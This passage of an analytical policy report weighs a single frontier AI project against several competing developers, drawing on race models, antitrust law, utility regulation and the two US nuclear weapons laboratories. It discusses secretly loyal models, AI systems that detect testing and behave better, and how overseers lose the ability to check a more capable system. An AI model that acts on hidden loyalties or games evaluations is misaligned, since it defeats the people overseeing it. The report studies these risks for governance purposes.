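A rival developer has the expertise to recognize misconduct and a reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson are especially worried about secret loyalties, where somebody trains a model to serve one person or group without telling its other users. An ordinary customer could not detect such a loyalty, and if only one project existed, few people outside it would know how to look.

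Competition also leads developers to sell their best models to keep up with one another, which gives other people access. A lone project would not have this reason to sell, and could keep its strongest system for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can give more attention to one project than to five. Hadshar and Davidson fear that exclusive access and close government ties would together make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier.

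With only one frontier developer, staff and users would also lose their alternatives. Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and build models elsewhere, but a researcher who left the only frontier project would have to give up frontier work. Users would have no rival provider whose bias offset their own provider's, as the rival drug companies' biases offset each other for the doctor.

Rules could replace some of this, for example by requiring the project to let other firms sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition, because a government can repeal a rule, while a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive. Their best guess is that one Western project would be worse than several, but they call the question very unclear and say that no one should be confident that merging would be good.

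### What a single project provides

The main argument for a single project is that it has nobody to race. Felstead cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which warns that enmity between teams "can increase the danger of an AI-disaster". A small model shows how this happens.

Suppose n teams race to build a powerful system. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Nobody knows beforehand how skilled any team is, only that each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and m. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster at 0.

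If all teams choose s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, so the cut gains it e × s × d/m. But the team wins one race in n anyway, and its system is then more dangerous by d, which costs it d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

s = m / (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when m is 1.

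| Number of teams | A rival's safe win is worth nothing (e = 1) | A rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. So does a small m, which means the teams are close in skill. With m at 2, the 80% in the bottom row falls to 60%. Today's developers are good comparators because they are close in skill, but that closeness also gives them more reason to cut corners.

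The model assumes that a team gains nothing from safety except survival, since no buyer prefers a safer system and no court or regulator punishes a dangerous one. It also assumes that a lone team is perfectly careful, which ignores the slack that economists expect in a monopoly. The zeros in the first row therefore reflect only the absence of a race.

A single project would also be easier to stop. If five projects face the same warning sign, and each has an 80% chance of stopping whatever the others do, there is only a 33% chance that all five stop.

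Protecting models from theft works similarly, because a thief needs to break into only one of five companies to get a powerful model. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target. They expect fewer criminals to succeed, but are less sure about China, which has the means to try harder.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues for at least a temporary monopoly, jointly owned by democratic countries. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months, while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, could be hugely valuable. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would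 accept if it gave the project enough of a lead to slow down later.

### Five chances of disaster

Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and their failures are independent. The chance that none fails is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. If all five share the same faults and fail together, the chance is only 10%, but comparing the projects cannot reveal a fault that they all have.

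| Arrangement | Chance of at least one disaster | Could a rival reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | There is no rival |
| Five projects that always fail together | 10% | No |
| Five independent projects | 41% | Yes |
| Five projects, with a 5% chance of a fault in all of them and a separate 5% chance for each | 26% | Only a fault that is not shared |

Today's developers probably most resemble the bottom row, since their models share many mistakes but not all.

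Whether 41% is worse than 10% depends on the kind of disaster. If a project's failure does limited damage and the other four can help repair it, the main risk is that all five fail at once. The chance of that is 10% if they always fail together and one in 100,000 if they fail independently. If one failure is enough to cause irreversible harm everywhere, the relevant figure is the 41% chance that at least one fails.

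Rivals reduce the 41% risk only when they find faults before a disaster. They would have to catch 79% of the faults to match the single project's 10% risk. They would have to catch 90% if a single project, free from the race, could halve its risk to 5%, but only 56% if it grew careless without rivals and its risk doubled to 20%.

Nobody knows what share of a developer's problems its rivals would catch. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A sole developer would not have had that prompt. But the earliest break-in Anthropic found dated from April, so the search came about three months too late to prevent it.

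### Why the two sides disagree

One disagreement is about how often rivalry makes developers safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) gives some evidence from hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits say they joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account favours Anthropic, which Amodei heads. Anthropic and three of its rivals have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which is evidence on the other side. Amodei admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying ahead Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

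Another question is whether governments can restrain several developers without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson think this is quite feasible, but say they could be wrong because good regulation is hard in a young field. The United States has since shown that it can at least hold back individual models. According to Fortune (2026), in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune also reports that the government did this with few rules and little transparency. Holding back a finished product is also easier than controlling how a company uses a model inside its laboratories, where a race to automate research would take place.

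MacAskill expects a large Western lead to leave room for caution, while Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger in the West to make China speed up and try harder to steal models. The only recent evidence is the reaction to a milder proposal, Amodei's call in September for slower development. Chinese state media treated it as an attempt to hold China back, and China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. These editorials don't show how much faster China could go, which depends partly on its supply of chips.

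The two sides also rank the dangers differently. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems escaping human control below 10%, which makes dictatorship a relatively greater concern for them. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is more likely than not could accept their whole account of how power concentrates and still prefer one project.

### Slowing down without merging

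Developers could stay separate and agree to slow down together. In the race between five bitter rivals, safety falls to 0.2 and each team wins one race in five, so each team's prospects are worth 0.04. If all five agreed on full safety, each team's prospects would be worth 0.20. But if one team secretly cut its safety to 0.6 while the others kept to the agreement, it would win about 60% of the time, and its prospects would be worth 0.36. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies after their employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

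Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it weakened in 2026, shows the effect of competitive pressure. A company that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do must be willing to fall behind. If it promises to pause only when it is well ahead, it may never have to, because leads in this field last a few months.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the race in three steps. Each developer would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that rivals could trust that nobody was secretly cutting safety. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day.

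Anthropic took the first step alone, and OpenAI said it would follow. According to thezvi, neither has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect commercial secrets. In November Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. So a company can slow down a little by itself. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the difference gives some idea of how long a delay Anthropic thinks it can accept alone.

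The leading company may not be the right one to propose how fast the industry should move. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal. A limit on everybody's progress would help to preserve its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI start-up, objected that incumbents get to write the rules for frontier companies and shut out newcomers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the proposal. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. As with New York's car inspections, this incentive protects buyers better than it protects everybody else.

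### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

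In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others should also stop work on similar models until somebody has investigated the models and made them safe. They described four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

| Version | How it works | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
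| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause | Considerable, because it looks like a restriction on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, and pauses if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
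| Legal requirement | The law obliges developers to test and pause | None |

Lawyers disagree about the two middle versions. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so favour competition. The law firm Vinson & Elkins considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for a pact to slow innovation, according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). Lawyers more widely accept that developers may test models together and share information about threats. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a court would treat companies that agree to slow down very differently from companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetable.

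A court may soon have to decide whether four developers illegally agreed to slow down. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all subscribers. They say that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' posts were acceptances. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

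AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to a Law360 headline. Altman has said OpenAI doesn't have to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, and two former antitrust officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, agree that cooperation on safety doesn't need one. As a smaller remedy, the government could issue guidance that courts should judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason, as Lawfare suggests.

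### Pacing and collusion

An agreement among frontier developers to slow down resembles the one between the two water companies that both kept their costs at 20. In each case, all parties gain if everyone keeps the agreement, but any one of them could gain more by breaking it alone. The water companies' customers paid for the managers' easy life, while people outside the AI race would be safer if the developers slowed down. They would also wait longer for whatever good the models could do, which is the loss the subscribers complain about.

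When developers agree to hold something back, the effect on a regulator who relies on comparison depends mostly on what it is. The three developers in the example have models that misbehave 2, 4 and 9 times in every 1,000 test runs. If they agree to delay new models by three months, their test results still differ, and the regulator can still see that a rate of 2 is possible. If they agree that nobody will do more about safety than the worst of them, all three report 9, and the regulator may conclude that 9 is the best anyone can do.

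European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Roger Alford, a law professor and former antitrust official, warns that AI developers could face similar charges if they agreed not to use certain safety measures.

American antitrust law does not fully match the regulator's needs. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which companies follow one another's lead without agreeing to, as a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Two developers that quietly stop improving their safety tests, each seeing that the other has stopped, may therefore be within the law. An open contract to pause is legally much riskier, even though outsiders could read and check it.

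Even an honest agreement between developers makes comparing them less useful. If they adopt the same safety standards, tests and evaluators, they are more likely to overlook the same things. A regulator could reduce this risk by making them agree on when to stop and what they must prove before continuing, while letting each decide how to prove it.

### Between one project and several

Hadshar and Davidson sketch an arrangement in which a central project would do only pretraining (the first stage of training) and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers could switch between sellers, and only one project would train at the frontier.

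Comparing the sellers would not expose faults they all inherit from the central model. Suppose the model misbehaves 3 times in every 1,000 test runs because of its pretraining, and three sellers' adaptations add 1, 2 and 6 cases, for totals of 4, 5 and 9. The comparison identifies the careless seller, but the 3 inherited cases seem unavoidable, as did the problems caused by one contractor's bad pipes in two water districts.

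The opposite arrangement keeps several frontier developers but requires each to get a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable model. That body can stop any of them from going further, while their pretraining stays separate. The body still has to judge the models, and every developer depends on its judgment.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest keeping the leader from getting too far ahead. One way would be to make it sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Rivals would then stay close enough to compete and to recognize what the leader was doing. But their models would be copies of the leader's older ones, with the same mistakes as well as the same abilities.

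MacAskill proposes an international project in which member governments that do not fully trust one another would take the place of rival companies. He models it on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and when to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries, which means at least six of the nine he proposes.

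The leaders of each founding country could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows it, each country would also hold one part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of the countries would have to agree before anyone could use it. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. They would let the other members block an abuse they had noticed, but without a second model for comparison, the members might not notice it.

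## Discipline where there is no rival

The governments in MacAskill's project would depend on one supplier whose work they could not easily judge. Governments have been in this position before, with gas, cable television and nuclear warheads. They have tried leaving the market open to newcomers, auctioning the monopoly, paying for a second organization, and comparing the supplier with its own past or with a fixed standard. Each substitute restores only some of the four conditions for discipline (visible results, a usable alternative, independent comparators, and a reward that matches what the overseer wants).

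### The threat of entry

In 1982 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out the theory of contestable markets. It holds that even a monopoly will keep its prices down if another firm could enter its market and leave without losing money.

Suppose one ferry serves an island. It carries 200 passengers a day and costs 1,000 a day to run, so a fare of 5 just covers the cost. If the owner charges 8, an outsider can hire a boat, charge 7, earn 400 a day until the owner cuts his fare, and then return the boat. An owner who expects this charges 5 even if no outsider ever comes. He also has to keep waste low, because a more efficient outsider could undercut him.

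The outsider must be able to get its money back when it leaves. If it has to build a pier for 20,000 that nobody would buy afterwards, the 20,000 is a sunk cost. If the owner needs ten days to respond with a lower fare, entry is profitable only if the outsider earns more than 2,000 a day in that time, or 10 a passenger. As long as people keep travelling, the owner can charge almost 15 without attracting a rival. If he can respond in five days, he can charge almost 25.

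A legal right to enter a market may achieve little, as the British gas industry shows. Armstrong and Sappington (2006), in *Regulation, Competition, and Liberalization*, recount that Britain let other firms use British Gas's pipelines from 1982. After the company was privatized in 1986, its prices for large customers were unregulated, and rivals were free to compete for those customers. Competition did not emerge until 1990, when British Gas still supplied 93% of the gas in this market. One reason for the delay was that the government had put few limits on what the company charged rivals for using its pipelines.

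British Gas also charged more to industrial customers who could not reasonably switch to another source of energy, such as electricity. This suggests that an existing alternative restrained its prices more than the possibility of a new gas supplier did. New rules later required the company to cut its share of the large-customer market to 40% by 1995.

Chile opened its telephone industry to competition in 1982, but competition remained limited until the state began to settle disputes over connecting rival networks. From 1994 it also made callers choose a company for each long-distance call. By 2003 competitors supplied nearly a quarter of fixed lines. In both countries, the government had to help create an alternative that customers could use.

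### Bidding for the monopoly

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that firms could compete for a market even if only one of them could serve it. A city would invite bids and give the franchise to the firm that promised the lowest price. If three firms could supply cable television at costs of 9, 10 and 12 a month, the first would win with a bid just under 10, and the city would not have to know anybody's costs. On the day of the auction, the city has other firms it could choose. It can also decide what to reward, as long as it can write that into the contract.

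According to Crocker and Masten (1996), the proposal for franchise bidding led Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg to make the first detailed comparisons of markets and regulation as ways to govern a monopoly. Williamson's *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) examines Oakland, California, where the company that won the cable television franchise renegotiated its terms once it was the incumbent.

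A winner can do this because replacing it is expensive. In the invented example above, suppose that delay, a new auction and taking over or duplicating the cables would cost the city the equivalent of 3 a month per customer. The next-best firm would charge 10, so the winner can raise its price to almost 13 before the city would do better to replace it. Bidders who expect this will promise a very low price to get the franchise, so the auction may select the firm that is best at renegotiating or most willing to make promises it can't keep.

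Williamson and Goldberg thought such problems were inherent in long-term investment under uncertainty, and that franchising might cause more trouble than regulation. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* describes a case that went better. London Underground invited bids for a 30-year contract to operate, maintain, repair and renew its electricity network, and did not run into Oakland's problems. But the study appeared soon after the bidding, so problems could still have arisen later in the contract. The Underground was also buying the service for its own use, which probably made it a better judge of the bids than a city council buying television for other people.

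In *Contestable Licensing*, Neeman and Orosel (2004) propose that a firm hold its licence only until another offers to pay more for it, so the threat of replacement lasts throughout the franchise. They designed this for services whose quality people can observe but cannot prove in court. The scheme produces efficient outcomes in their model. In Oakland, however, the incumbent's advantages came from the cost of replacing it, which a new licence would not remove by itself.

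### Two weapons laboratories

American nuclear warheads have a single customer, the government, which cannot judge on its own whether a new design would work. In 1952 the government founded a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos in New Mexico, which had built the first atomic bombs. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore had orders to work on deliberately different designs, partly to reduce the risk of blind spots. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed by 1955. The laboratories went on to hold more than 50 formal design competitions, which helped make warheads small enough for missiles on submarines.

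Los Alamos also showed that one of Livermore's best-known ideas, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb, was infeasible. But nuclear tests ultimately settled most questions, and the United States carried out more than 1,000 of them before it stopped in 1992.

Since then the laboratories have relied much more on computer simulations and on checking each other. They use different programs and different models of the physics, including how plutonium behaves. When both get similar results, they trust them more, and when the results differ, they look for the reason. Since a 2008 initiative, each laboratory's director has also asked a team at the other laboratory to assess his warheads with its own models. The law adds a further check. *Title 50 War and National Defense*, part of the United States Code, requires each laboratory to have "red teams" that challenge its annual assessments and include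 experts from both of the other weapons laboratories. (The third, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts.)

The National Academies found that review had resolved long-standing differences over plutonium and increased confidence in the warheads. Reviewers with less related experience also helped. In-house reviews at Sandia had missed a mathematical error in a safety system, but a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found it. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it.

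The National Academies found few cases in which review had led to a major change of course. They suggested that its most important benefit might come beforehand, when designers recalculate everything for the reviewers and notice their own mistakes. They also looked for problems that review had missed and found no clear examples, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because without test explosions a fault that both laboratories missed would probably stay hidden.

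Their account also suggests that review and competition can get in each other's way. The assessments begun in 2008 have no winner or loser and do not affect funding, and the results go only to the director who asked for them. Laboratory directors thought these features were important to the assessments' success, but they also mean that the assessments provide an independent comparison with little reward or penalty. In an earlier contest to design a replacement warhead, each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting that included the military customers. Both designs improved, but the laboratories were left with resentments that remained in 2015.

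The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns to shrink the weapons laboratories, suspects that the reviews have more to do with protecting both laboratories' programmes and funding than with objective criticism. The laboratories depend on the same budget, so they have a reason to go easy on each other. But their disagreements over plutonium show that they don't simply endorse each other's work.

### What the second laboratory costs

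The National Academies recommended keeping both independent design capabilities. They acknowledged the extra cost and judged that the benefits were likely to be greater, but gave no figure.

*Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher 1997), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, provides a rough upper limit on the saving from moving much of the scientific work on warheads to a single design laboratory, which was one of its cheaper options. The government planned to spend about $4 billion a year on maintaining its warheads. About half of this was for the scientific programme, which all three laboratories shared, and the rest was for monitoring the weapons and making parts. The move could therefore have saved only part of the roughly $2 billion a year planned for the scientific programme.

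An advisory panel chaired by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, had already recommended moving weapons design from Livermore to Los Alamos. According to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*, the panel thought Livermore had more redundancy than any other Energy Department laboratory. It accepted that the warheads needed independent review, but did not think this alone justified two design laboratories.

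President Clinton announced in August 1995 that the United States would end all nuclear tests, and on 25 September he decided to keep all three laboratories. In a statement reported by the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1995), he called their vitality essential to confidence in the warheads. This order of events makes sense because independent comparison is more useful when the overseer can no longer test the product.

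A second laboratory also needs real work to stay competent. In 2015 the National Academies warned that within a decade or so nobody at either design laboratory would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon. They proposed a competition about every five years in which the laboratories would build prototypes that never entered service. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has since received substantial design work. Its *Science & Technology on a Mission* (2026) says the laboratory is responsible for the W87-1, the first modern warhead made entirely of new parts, and for a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile.

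Livermore also still reviews Los Alamos. The *LLNL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2020) credits Livermore's managers with delivering everything due in the independent assessments of four warheads. The report shows that the reviews took place, but not how thorough they were.

### Comparison with the past or with a fixed standard

A regulator with no second company to look at can still compare a company with itself. After privatization, the average price that British Gas charged smaller customers could rise each year by no more than

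inflation + the rise in what it paid for gas − X

where X was the improvement the regulator expected. X was 2% in 1986, and the regulator raised it to 5% in 1992. The company kept any savings beyond X, so it had a reason to cut its costs.

Choosing X is difficult. The water company's cost is 12 when it could be 9. Ignoring inflation, a price that starts at 12 takes more than 14 years to reach 9 if X is 2%, but less than six years if X is 5%. The regulator therefore has to guess how low the cost could be, which it could have learned from a neighbouring company's accounts. Armstrong and Sappington note that many people thought 2% too low for British Gas, and that a generous limit raises the price a government gets when it sells a company. The rule also allowed British Gas to pass on whatever it paid for gas, which weakened its reason to look for cheaper supplies.

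Comparing an organization with its own past reveals changes, but not faults that were there from the start. In the 1970s, a Minnesota iron mine would have looked normal against its own record, even though work rules kept its machines idle.

A fixed standard can expose a long-standing fault but does not explain its cause. A nuclear test, for example, showed whether a warhead worked but not always why. The National Academies say that test explosions would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers found.

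### A single dominant AI system

None of these sources discusses AI, so what follows is inference from cases that differ from it in important ways.

The threat of entry would probably be weak. A newcomer could rent computing power and stop renting it, but it could not recover the money it spent on training, and its model would be worth little if the leader soon released a better one. If training took a year, the leader would have a year to respond. If governments created a single project by law, they would be deliberately removing the threat of entry.

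A government could instead auction the right to run the project for, say, five years. By the end of that term the operator would have the model and the staff who understood it, so it would be in a stronger position than Oakland's cable company was. The government could reduce this advantage by owning the data centres and the model's parameters and letting firms bid only to operate them. But a new operator would inherit the old model and its faults, so the auction would not provide an independent comparator.

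The easiest comparison is with an older version of the same system. It can reveal a new fault, including one that somebody deliberately introduced into the latest version. It can also show improvement. Anthropic, for example, found that its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a replica of the company's worst accident. But successive versions often share data, methods and staff, and models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing versions would not reveal a secret loyalty that all of them share.

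Human performance offers a comparison from outside that lineage of models, although models learn much of what they know from human writing. People can redo a sample of the system's work when they can judge the answer, as with a translation or a short program. They cannot do this for a plan whose effects will take ten years to appear.

The comparison also becomes less informative as the system improves. Suppose the system is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, human experts are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The system and the experts will disagree on 10.8% of the questions, and the system will be wrong in only one in twelve of those disagreements. An overseer who cannot otherwise establish the right answer will soon get used to siding with the system. Humans can then check only things that do not take greater ability to see, such as whether the system deleted a log or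 used a password without permission.

A separately built rival comes closest to restoring independence, as long as it stays separate. The National Academies have reported concern that the weapons laboratories could lose their independence as staff move between them and officials encourage them to share programs. An AI rival that hired the leader's researchers or trained on the output of the leader's models would have the same problem. Any AI rival would also have a harder task than Livermore, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, may detect that it is being tested and behave better.

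A project could also set up a second internal team with its own data and code. This would cost less than a separate organization, but in-house reviewers can miss errors, as they did with the mathematical error at Sandia.

An AI rival might be dangerous too. Suppose the single system has a 10% chance of a disastrous fault, and its developers would catch a fifth of such faults in time, leaving a risk of 8%. If a rival's review raised the share caught to three fifths, the risk would fall to 4%. But to know what to look for, the rival may need a system nearly as capable. If that system has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 7%. If its chance of causing a disaster is above about 4%, the public would be safer without the rival. The rival could lower this risk by keeping its system inside the laboratory, since it can review another system without selling its own.

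Livermore took about three years to produce working designs, and Los Alamos was still running during that time. If governments merged all frontier development into one project and only later began to distrust it, they would have to fund a new rival and then wait for it to become competent.
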